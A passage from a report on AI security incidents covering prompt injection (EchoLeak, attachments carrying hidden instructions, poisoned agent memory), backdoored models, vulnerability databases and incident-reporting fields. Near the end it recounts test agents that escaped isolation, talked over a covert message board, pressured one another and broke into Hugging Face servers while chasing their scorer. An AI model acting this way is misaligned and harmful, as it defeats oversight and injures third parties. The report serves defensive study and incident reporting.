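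An automated attack may also finish before anyone can respond. The framework sets out in advance who can take a model offline. An engineer does it, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the lawyers advise. Even that may be too slow for a chatbot that can email thousands of claims in a few minutes, and the insurer would need a limit that takes effect automatically.

### Why a replay can fail

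An investigator may try to reproduce the failure by giving the chatbot the same attachment again. But a language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it may respond differently to the same input. If the hidden instructions work 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 replays will reproduce the attack. The investigator would need 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, and might reasonably stop long before then and conclude that the attachment was harmless.

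A successful replay does not prove much either, since the chatbot might sometimes send claims to the wrong person without any attack. The investigator has to run the test many times with the hidden instructions and many times without them, then compare how often claims go to the wrong person. Turning off the chatbot's randomness makes the results more repeatable, but the chatbot was not using that setting when the fraudster attacked it.

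To reproduce an incident, an investigator needs the same model and everything it read at the time. The supplier may have replaced the model since, and a search of the policy documents may now return different passages. An attack that nobody can reproduce may be recorded as a malfunction, which would make attacks look rarer than they are.

### What practitioners say about attacks on them

Surveys of companies can only count the attacks that respondents have noticed. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. If such an organisation reports no attacks, that is very weak evidence that none occurred.

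Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks. The participants reported a few real attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs altered to fool a model. Companies had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. If the same is true of monitoring, companies that expect no attacks will be the least likely to find any, which will seem to confirm their expectation.

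The 2023 survey of 271 practitioners asked how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with quartiles near 25 and 75, much as they probably would have if people were guessing. The researchers judged the answers too uninformative to use and left them out of the analysis.

All three surveys came before AI agents were widespread, but more recent accounts suggest that monitoring is still patchy. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes a separate NIST report from March 2026, based on workshops and a literature review. According to that report, logs were scattered across systems and monitoring tools had no widely accepted standards.

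In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the advisory company Gartner, likewise warns that security teams cannot observe many of the important risks. He also predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will result from breaches of company policy or misguided AI behaviour rather than attacks. The article gives no data to support that figure, and the proportion would be hard to know if security teams cannot observe the risks.

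The evidence that attackers rarely use gradients is fairly good, though old. The evidence on prompt injection is too weak to show whether attacks are rare or go unseen. There are good reasons to think that companies would miss many injections, but nobody has shown that many have occurred.

### Spending before the answer is known

Whether a detector is worth buying depends on how often attacks actually happen. If they are rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with the scanners on model hubs. Suppose the insurer's chatbot has a million conversations a year, and a detector catches nearly every attack but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. About 1% of its alarms would be real if there were ten attacks a year, compared with about half if there were 1,000.

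If attacks on models are rare, the insurer should spend its money on device security, careful handling of passwords and training staff to recognise fake recruiters. Grosse and colleagues found that many of their 32 incidents came from neglecting established security and privacy practices, which also supports starting there. If attacks are common but unseen, the insurer should spend more on logs and on people who can interpret them.

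Narrow permissions and an up-to-date list of the chatbot's keys and accounts are worth having either way, since they also limit the damage if an attacker simply steals the chatbot's password. The insurer should pay for these before it buys an AI-specific detector. It should also keep basic logs of what the chatbot reads and does, since it cannot create them after an attack.

Companies could also measure how many attacks they miss. The insurer could have testers attack the chatbot without warning the security team, and count how many attempts the team notices. Suppose the team notices 10% of the test attacks and no real ones all year. There could still have been 28 real attacks, because the team would have about a 5% chance (0.9²⁸) of missing them all. If the team noticed 90% of the tests, even two missed attacks would be unlikely. The estimate depends on how closely the tests resemble real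 attacks, and criminals may be clumsier or more careful than the testers.

Decoys would give a more direct count. The insurer could add fake claims to its database that no customer or employee has any reason to open. If the chatbot opens one, something has gone wrong, and a person can investigate without recognising the attack in advance. On a larger scale, researchers could run decoy agents with email addresses and fake customer data, and record how many injected instructions arrive each month. That would count attempts even when the agents resist them, but it would miss criminals who choose their victims individually, as the Binance attackers did.

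When someone discovers a new prompt injection, a randomly chosen group of companies could also search their stored prompts for earlier copies of it. Finding many that nobody had noticed would be strong evidence that attacks go unseen. Repeatedly finding none would make the case that attacks are rare much stronger than it is now, at least for the kinds of attack the companies knew to look for.

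## Why vulnerability lists and AI incident databases miss attacks on AI

Companies can search their old prompts for a newly discovered injection only if its first victim tells them what to look for. Two kinds of public record might help. Vulnerability lists, especially CVE, cover flaws in particular products, and AI incident databases collect cases in which an AI system harmed somebody. But if a fraudster's attachment made one insurer's chatbot email out 40 claims, a second insurer trying to protect its own chatbot from the same trick would probably learn little from either kind of record.

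### Flaws in products and harm to people

The CVE list dates from 1999. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, often the product's supplier, and that organisation publishes a short record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy. Other systems build on these records. CVSS scores a flaw's severity out of 10, and CWE, a catalogue of weaknesses, groups flaws by type.

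A CVE number is essentially a name for a vulnerability, and the CVE list was not designed as a history of attacks. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a company should deal with it first. To decide that, the company also needs to know whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability.

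The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Its main fields cover what happened, when, who deployed the system and who was harmed. The OECD runs a similar monitor and has drafted a common reporting framework that standards bodies are considering building on. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses in models, but includes bias and poor performance as well as security flaws. One of its two reports from 2025 involved no attacker. It describes a sentiment classifier that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country.

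AIID depends heavily on journalists, so an attack that no reporter hears about is unlikely to be recorded there. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIID's leading sources in May 2024 were American and British news outlets, and that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents.

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections as they stood on 25 June 2025.

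| Collection | Entries | Covers attacks on AI? | Can others reproduce the entries? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | More than 4,500 | Yes, among other harms | No | Media, research papers |
| AI Risk Database | More than 2,000 | Yes, exclusively | Yes | Submissions |
| huntr, a bug bounty site | More than 1,500 | No, ordinary software flaws | Yes | Submissions |
| AIID | More than 1,000 | Yes, among other harms | No | Media, research papers |
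| Deepfake database | 200 | No, only harmful uses of AI | No | Media |
| AVID | 53 | Yes, among other problems | No | Media, research papers |
| LVE, on language models | 36 | Yes, among other problems | Yes | Media, research papers, submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Yes, among other incidents | No | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Yes, among other incidents | No | Media, research papers |

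The AI Risk Database contains few incidents, Bieringer and colleagues note, even though it looks like the place to search for attacks. The other collections that cover attacks mix them with other entries, so readers have to pick them out.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that AIID had reached 1,366 incidents by March 2026, while AVID's website showed only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. AIID has optional fields for the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure, but these are blank in most entries, so counting the attacks among the 1,366 incidents would require reading them.

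Anyone looking for attacks on AI in the CVE list has to sort the records first. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a team of AI agents to divide the records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. Maugeri considers it unclear whether CVE is ready to capture flaws in AI adequately.

### The argument for a separate system

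Bieringer and colleagues think that applying either kind of reporting to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail". They object that the harm databases leave out what a defender needs. The OECD framework has 29 fields, including who was harmed and how, but none for the attacker, the attacker's abilities or the weakness that made the attack possible. The second insurer would learn from such a report that a competitor's chatbot had leaked claims, but not that an attachment had contained instructions.

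Those details also affect what is safe to publish. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article by co-authors of the same paper on the OECD's AI website, explains the usual reasoning in cybersecurity. A public warning does little harm if attackers already know a method, but if few people know it, secrecy is better until suppliers have fixed the flaw. A report that covers only the harm gives no basis for deciding whether to publish a warning.

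One objection to CVE is that a company may refuse to share its model or data, whereas most CVE records concern software that outsiders can obtain and inspect. Another is that many attacks on AI are not specific to one product. Almost any model that accepts outside input is vulnerable to some manipulation of that input, so reporting that a certain model has this weakness adds little. Bieringer and colleagues would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

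A software supplier can usually fix a reported flaw before it becomes public, but an AI developer may have no reliable fix. It may also be impossible to prove the cause, because poisoned data, reused weights and faulty code can produce the same behaviour. That uncertainty makes it easier for each company or team to treat the problem as somebody else's.

The number of incidents could also be a problem. An attack on AI can be a single query, and there may be hundreds of ways to word or calculate it. Disclosing a serious software vulnerability often requires engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers, and no company could repeat that process for every successful prompt.

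Finally, the severity of a failure depends on the application. A vision model that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but merely annoying at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A useful report has to describe the application and also let readers judge whether the attack would work elsewhere.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an attack was on the AI. A thief can steal a model by copying the file or by sending enough queries to train an imitation, and the owner may record either as a leaked model. AIID has an entry about an AI trading agent that transferred 55.5 ether (a cryptocurrency) after someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through its dashboard. Readers can't tell from the headline whether the attacker fooled the model or broke into the dashboard, and the two would need different remedies.

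### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE number

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot answers an employee's question by retrieving relevant emails and files. If it retrieved the attacker's email, instructions hidden there could make it put private information into a web address on the attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, notes that a dozen other products had already suffered similar attacks, in which the data escaped when the user clicked a link. EchoLeak worked without a click, and Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how it combined several tricks, including ways to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and its removal of links.

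Microsoft completed a patch for the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, no attacker had used the flaw and customers did not need to install anything.

The disclosure of EchoLeak was ordinary in most respects. The flaw was in a named product, the supplier accepted responsibility and fixed it, and Aim Labs could explain it without access to Copilot's weights. EchoLeak is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that CVE cannot handle prompt injection at all.

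However, the patch closed only this route. Willison expects the same kind of attack on any system that combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. CWE already lists the general weakness as CWE-1427, which covers software that builds prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from developers' instructions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links it to CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to read private discussions.

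CISA's note on the GitLab record lists its exploitation status as "none". CVE can therefore register prompt injections, and readers can find out whether anyone is known to have used them. But these two records describe what researchers found, so counting such records would not show how often criminals attack.

Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on the supplier. OpenAI (2025) generally does not reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, so a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT might never appear on the list. This policy may conflict with the CVE rules, which forbid refusing a number solely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If a supplier declines to number a flaw that is already public, the CVE programme can have another organisation assign the number, but this helps little when the supplier fixes the flaw and nobody outside hears about it.

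### One jailbreak, four companies

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes chatbots from four companies explain how to forge a garage invoice. The prompt would probably not get a CVE number. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and directs people to a different reporting channel. The CVE rules also advise against counting a trick that evades a detector as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the supplier explicitly promised to detect that pattern. If the prompt did qualify, it would need four separate numbers under the CVE rules, because the models share no code.

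NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* discusses whether a CVE number would help users find and fix a fault in one particular model, or would only repeat that all models are open to this class of attack. A CVE for the invoice paragraph would mostly do the latter. AIID would have no entry either until a forged invoice harmed someone, and a press report of the fraud might not include the paragraph's wording.

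Bieringer and colleagues' argument is convincing here. The four companies need the attack paragraph and a list of the models it works on, but neither vulnerability lists nor AI incident databases are designed to provide them. There is also no date by which all four companies could promise a complete fix, so the usual agreement to stay silent until a patch is ready does not work.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets" instead. Organisations would collect harmful prompts and release them in batches, which developers could use to harden their next models. This would spread out the work and give developers some warning. But an attack already in use could have to wait for the next batch, so urgent cases would need a faster route.

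### A poisoned model and its descendants

CVE is more useful when someone plants a backdoor in a popular base model. Its rules allow a CVE number for a product that an attacker has altered to make it malicious. NVIDIA otherwise opposes assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models, but it might make an exception for deliberately poisoned weights because the affected file is distinct and people can track it.

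The difficulty of proving the cause matters less here than Bieringer and colleagues suggest. Investigators may never learn which training documents created the backdoor or who wrote them, but the insurer can stop using the model once it has the file's hash and a credible account of what the model does.

Models fine-tuned from a backdoored base model are harder to number. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number, and those that don't should get their own. This works for a software library, but a fine-tuned model may have kept its parent's backdoor, weakened it or lost it. If the base model had 24 known descendants, as did the sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced, somebody would have to test each one before deciding how many CVE numbers to issue. Treating all 25 models as one vulnerability would be quicker, but it would label some harmless models as vulnerable.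 Either way, a separate record would still be needed to show which models were derived from which.

### The T-shirt and the traffic camera

The OECD article describes a failure it classes as accidental. A British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined someone who had nothing to do with it. Anyone who reads about this could try to cause the same error deliberately by printing a neighbour's number plate on a shirt and walking past a camera.

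To judge that danger, a security team would need to know the camera's make, which other products share its components and how closely the text must resemble a plate. The OECD framework does not cover these details. If a researcher showed that the trick worked reliably, the camera's flaw might well qualify for a CVE number, because the trick would put false information into an official record. But nobody is responsible for checking accidents for methods an attacker could copy.

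The article therefore calls for a clear way to escalate a report from safety incident to security incident, which is an argument against separating the two completely. Bieringer and colleagues restrict AI security incidents to events caused by attacks, and a database that strictly applied their definition would have rejected the T-shirt case. A company may also report a malfunction and later discover that someone caused it.

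### Extending the existing systems

Gekker and colleagues propose adding attacks on weights, training and deployed models to standards that security teams already use: ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, and STIX and TAXII, a common format and protocol for sharing threat information. They write that the priority should be "extensions and mappings rather than bespoke or parallel taxonomies". Their main practical reason is that a company is more likely to act on a warning that fits its existing tools and procedures.

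The paper considers the existing channels inadequate because they are not designed to collect reports of attacks on AI from competing companies, remove the sensitive details and pass on the lessons. As a result, companies often learn what another has discovered only when the same thing happens to them. The paper's experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the priorities. The paper favours a dedicated organisation, like those in finance and energy, that would mostly use existing formats.

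Bieringer and colleagues' position is closer to this than the phrase "doomed to fail" suggests. Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks co-wrote both papers. Bieringer and colleagues want to reuse model cards and bills of materials, and to have an independent body receive the reports. The OECD article likewise offers a choice between adding attack-only security fields to the framework and flagging attacks for a separate but compatible process.

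The CVE Program has moved slowly towards including AI. When its AI working group asked members which flaws should get a CVE number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to January minutes from the CVE Program (2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* reports that the group had suggested distinguishing prompt injections that only get past a filter from those that cause conventional security harm. By that test, the attachment that stole claims would probably count, but the invoice paragraph would not.

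NVIDIA defends the focus on applications by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, where the website is at fault, not the database. Similarly, the insurer chose to let its chatbot open every claim, and only the insurer can change that. But SQL injection can be fully fixed and, as David C argues, prompt injection may never be. Giving the application's flaw a number in a vulnerability list identifies who should limit the damage, but not who can remove the cause. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it benefits if responsibility lies elsewhere.

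Many applications also fall outside CVE. Its rules advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would seem to exclude the internal tool that the Binance attackers hijacked. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a related gap, where an AI agent has more power than its task requires. The cause may be permissions that one company set too broadly, with no faulty version to list and no patch to install. The paper proposes that the company keep its own record of each such gap, with an owner and evidence that someone has closed it. That would help the insurer manage its chatbot, but other insurers would not see the record.

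Extending the current systems also requires agreement on what to add. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a proposal by Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli for a minimal set of details to include in AI vulnerability reports. A short common list would be easier to adopt than a new database. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* argues that AI agents need substantial changes to existing approaches, and a minimal vulnerability report might not describe how an attack on an agent unfolded.

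### Which premises survive

The complaint about the harm databases is correct, but the problem is fairly easy to fix. The OECD framework could include fields for the attacker, the method and the weakness. Getting people to fill them in is harder, as AIID's mostly empty fields show. Even official forms may reveal little about the cause at first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the European Commission asks for a likely cause in the initial report and the definitive cause in the final one.

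The premise about repair is a weak objection to CVE, because CVE's rules call for assigning a number to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists. It is a much stronger objection to the usual disclosure timetable, as the jailbreak shows. The premise about ownership fails for EchoLeak but holds for the jailbreak and for models derived from the poisoned one.

Confidentiality makes it harder to learn from an actual attack, although it did not prevent anyone from naming EchoLeak. The insurer's evidence includes customers' claims and perhaps a supplier's private model. Bieringer and colleagues propose reproducing the attack's method on a public model with other data. The insurer could replace the real claims with invented ones and try the attachment on an open model. If the attack worked, other companies would have good reason to test their own systems. They would learn little from a failure,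 since the open model might be less vulnerable or the insurer might have misunderstood why the original attack succeeded.

The premise about numbers is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows how often attackers succeed. Even if true, it would not justify abandoning CVE, because one software flaw can also lead to thousands of break-ins that all share the same CVE number. But it is a good reason to make incident reports short and machine-readable, especially as participants in the July forum said that vulnerability teams were already struggling to handle the many AI-generated reports about ordinary flaws.

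The attack on the insurer could therefore leave traces in several places, but none would be much use to the second insurer. CWE already lists the general weakness, CVE could list any fault the attachment exploited in a public product, and AIID might have a news story about the leaked claims. There would still be no record of the attack itself that includes the attachment's instructions and the chatbot's response and refers to the other entries by number.

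## What a shared report of an attack needs to contain

An attachment made the first insurer's chatbot email out 40 claims. The second insurer can protect itself against that attachment only if somebody writes down the right details. The right details depend on what readers want to do with them. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a September 2026 paper on attacks against AI agents, notes that the exact goal of incident reporting is still undefined. A report could warn other companies, help engineers find the cause, let someone reproduce the attack, add to a count of attacks or help a court decide who is liable.

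### From purposes to fields

Speed matters most for a warning. The second insurer's engineers need the attachment's hidden instructions, or a pattern to search for. They also need to know what let the attack work: the chatbot read attachments from strangers, could open any claim and could send email. The warning should include a step they can take that day, such as turning off the chatbot's email. They don't need the first insurer's name, the number of people harmed or the fraudster's identity.

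Finding the cause takes much more information. The first insurer's engineers need to see everything the chatbot read before it opened the claims, every tool call it made, the permissions it had and the defences that failed. They also need to know whether the supplier had recently changed the model.

To reproduce the attack, another company needs the exact model version, its settings and the complete input, with invented claims in place of the real ones. It also needs to know how often the attack worked, such as "3 successes in 60 attempts". Otherwise, it may stop after a few failed replays and wrongly decide that its chatbot is safe.

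Attacks can be counted using only a few fields, but everyone has to fill them in the same way. These include the date, the type of attack from a fixed list, whether the attack succeeded, and a link to any other report of the same event. Without that link, if the insurer, its model supplier and a customer each reported the leaked claims, a database would show three attacks instead of one.

A court would want to know who controlled each component, who approved the chatbot's permissions, and who received which warning and when. It would also want proof that nobody had altered the logs. Companies are least willing to publish these details, so a form that requires them at the start will probably attract fewer reports.

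No single document serves all these purposes well. A statistician wants answers chosen from a few fixed options, an investigator wants long, messy records, and the second insurer wants an answer before either of them is ready. The practical solution is for the company to file a short report that it can correct later, and to keep the supporting evidence.

### What the existing forms leave out

In March 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1*, a specification that sets out how any organisation can announce where it keeps its incident records, without a central database. It also describes a basic split between the information needed for AI safety and that needed for AI security.

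The form is in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), which builds on the OECD framework. Its other sources include a 2025 proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for mandatory reporting. Only eight of the form's 30 fields are required: the form version, a title, a description, the AI system's relationship to the incident, the submitter's details, a link to supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the name of the AI product are optional, so the insurer could file a valid report without specifying which chatbot leaked the claims or when.

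Bieringer and colleagues designed their 2024 taxonomy specifically for attacks. They asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain, combined the answers with existing model cards and databases, and arrived at 30 optional fields. When three of the researchers used a draft to classify known incidents, they mostly agreed, but differed over the type of harm and over whether an attack would work on other systems, which is the question the second insurer would care about most.

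The table compares these two forms with the additions for AI agents in *Beyond Predictable Paths*.

| Subject | ETSI, common form | Bieringer and colleagues, 2024 taxonomy | *Beyond Predictable Paths*, additions for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 fields, 8 required | 30 fields, all optional | 17 elements; which to require is undecided |
| Harm | Type, severity, consequences, who was affected | Type, security impact, laws broken | Missing |
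| Artefacts | Product name and version; free text on any link to the model or training data. Missing: file hashes | Model version, link to the weights, datasets, code libraries. Missing: a field for file hashes | Versions of tools and outside data. Missing: the model's own files |
| Lineage | Missing | Parent model and how someone adapted it. Missing: descendants | Missing |
| Attacker | Free text on whether the link to AI was "unintended or wrongful". Missing: method, abilities, identity | Intent, type of attack, who had access to what. Missing: identity | Who or what started each action. Missing: abilities, identity |
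| Reproduction | Optional free text on the steps | Model details, system prompt, hardware. Missing: success rate | Context, reasoning, tool calls, messages. Missing: success rate |

The lack of a hash is a serious gap. The taxonomy gives "Llama3.2:1B" as an example of a model version, but compressed copies made by third parties often keep the original model's name. If one of these copies contained a backdoor, readers of the report could not tell from the name whether they had that copy or a harmless one.

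Lineage is harder to record because the reporter usually knows only part of it. The insurer can name the base model it fine-tuned, which the taxonomy has a field for, but the insurer can't list everyone else who fine-tuned the same model. A hub could add the known descendants after receiving the report, which is another reason to let people extend reports later.

Knowing an attacker's abilities would help the second insurer, though knowing their name rarely would. An attack that needs only an email is a much wider threat than one that needs an employee's login. The taxonomy lists who had access to each component, so a reader might guess how the attacker got in, but it has no separate field for the access the attacker used.

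ETSI has announced a third part of its specification, a "security container", which could fill some of these gaps. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 25870 seems less likely to fill them. According to slides published by NIST, the draft currently has 36 data elements, the largest group of which describes harm, and its designers want it to stay compatible with the OECD framework.

### What changes when the system is an agent

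Suppose the insurer's chatbot reads the fraudster's attachment on Monday and saves a note to itself. On Thursday, a different policyholder asks an innocent question, and the chatbot reads the note and emails out the claims. A report containing only Thursday's question and the chatbot's response would make the attack look like a malfunction.

The 2024 taxonomy explicitly leaves out AI agents. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, who also worked on that taxonomy, drew on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry. The experts contributed on their own specialities and did not necessarily endorse the whole paper. The paper reports no trial of its list on real incidents, so the case for each element depends on the reason behind it.

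An investigator needs the full trace of messages, reasoning, tool calls and memory changes, because the harmful step may come long after the attack. The experts want companies to save the model's written reasoning, since some attacks work by manipulating it. But this reasoning may not reveal why the model acted, so investigators should check it against what the agent did.

**Context** is everything the model could read at each step, including search results and instructions from other programs. Some of it exists only while the agent is working, so the manipulated text may be lost if nobody saves it at the time.

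A record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory would connect Monday's attachment to Thursday's emails. A version number is enough for a fixed collection of documents, but the company has to save a full copy of anything that has no version number or that the agent can change.

**Intended and actual autonomy.** The insurer may require an employee to approve every email that contains claim data. If an employee has switched on automatic approval, the chatbot has more autonomy than the insurer intended. If a report records both levels, readers can tell whether to change the agent or the way people supervise it. ETSI's form has a single field for the highest level of autonomy, so it would not show the difference.

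**Tools available and tools used.** The list of available tools shows how far an attacker could have got. The record of actual calls, with the data sent and received, shows what happened. This record also helps distinguish failures caused by a broken or badly chosen tool from attacks that tricked the agent into using a sound one. The tools available and the tools used can differ greatly. Researchers found a similar gap in Android apps, which often request permissions they never use.

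**Delegated identity.** An agent may act through its own account or with the permissions of the person it is helping. If the chatbot opened the 40 claims with a claims handler's login, the database log would show the handler's name. The report therefore needs to include the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that made the first request to the account that carried out the last step. The chain also shows whether the insurer granted too much access or somebody bypassed the limits.

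**Communication between agents.** In a system of several agents, one can pass an attacker's instructions to the next, and the system can fail even though each agent works as designed. The experts want a record of the messages between agents, how the agents were meant to be arranged, and which agents actually took part.

A complete trace can still be hard to interpret. A log might show that an agent clicked on a certain spot on a web page, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". Agents may also run on several machines whose clocks disagree, so the log can show an effect before its cause. Nobody knows how much of the activity before and after an incident a company should keep on record. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months in some cases, but the paper warns that an attacker who plants instructions gradually could go undetected for longer.

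### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In the best-documented case for testing these fields, AI agents were the attackers instead of the usual targets. The 2024 taxonomy excludes attacks carried out using AI, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that its description of agents could also be used for cases like this one.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for each other in an internal service for installing software, then found a way through that service to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have material related to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its servers, using previously unreported flaws and login details that users had accidentally exposed.

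Three organisations have described these events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR employees and one from the research organisation Redwood Research wrote it.

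| Field | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI and METR, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An autonomous agent system; model unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol; about 700 agents |
| Purpose | Not given | To obtain solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR |
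| Way in | A malicious dataset that ran code on a server | Stolen login details and unknown flaws | A dated sequence of steps |
| Damage | Access to some internal datasets and several credentials | Access to test solutions in a production database | Code run on 41 dataset-processing workers; four private code repositories copied |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | None mentioned | Signs in May, June and early July |

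Hugging Face's disclosure was a good early warning. The company described in general terms how the intruder got in, said it had closed that route, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also said what it did not know, including which model had powered the attack and whether the intruder had reached customers' data. A form that did not accept "unknown" as an answer would have delayed this report or encouraged the company to guess.

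OpenAI learned of the intrusion from that disclosure, but did not recognise its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's security team to investigate its test environment.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

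These technical clues exposed the agents' role, which the public description of the attack could not do. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 16 July, sharing it privately with the server's owner might have exposed that role several days earlier. That could have mattered, because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. Publishing the name would have been riskier, since it could have alerted a human attacker or led people to blame a company for an intruder's use of its server.

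#### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had earlier evidence that its agents were escaping their limits. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity in a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of the software service. They took it offline, and OpenAI later rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July.

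According to OpenAI, responders had linked the June activity to a message board, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. A near-miss report in May with a field for recording communication between agents might have helped them connect the events. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI is the only source for this part of the story, since METR's investigation did not cover the events during training or the company's response.

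#### Dates, causes and counts

A report should give separate dates for the start, discovery and containment of an attack, and state which event it counts as the start. The attack on Hugging Face could be dated from several events. Agents left their first notes in May, rebuilt the message board on 8 July and first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts before 11 July because the agents first broke into other parties' systems and used them to launch the attack.

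The reported purpose of the attack also changed. OpenAI first concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that they seemed to be looking more for information about how the automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained the required answer by a shortcut but expected the scorer to check their method too. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A company that had copied the purpose from the July statement into its own risk assessment would have needed a correction.

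A single "root cause" field would not have been enough, because the incident had several causes. OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. Software flaws at both companies and the missed warnings also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

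If the reports aren't linked, a database could count Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's as two attacks. It could also count the agents' use of accounts on four other services as four more. Whether to count one attack or six depends on the purpose. A researcher who studies attackers would probably count one, while each affected service has its own breach to deal with.

#### The agent fields in practice

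OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became an organiser. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

Investigators also need the agents' messages to explain individual decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator who had only the first agent's reasoning would see that it had doubts, but would not know that another agent had pressured it.

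Many of the test environments also used the same password for the software service, which made the agents harder to tell apart. On Hugging Face, the agents used credentials belonging to ordinary users, so someone reading only the access log could have blamed people whose only mistake was exposing a password. The list of available tools would have been just as misleading, because it would have shown a service for installing packages but not that the agents used it as a message board and a route to the internet.

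### What to keep and what to release

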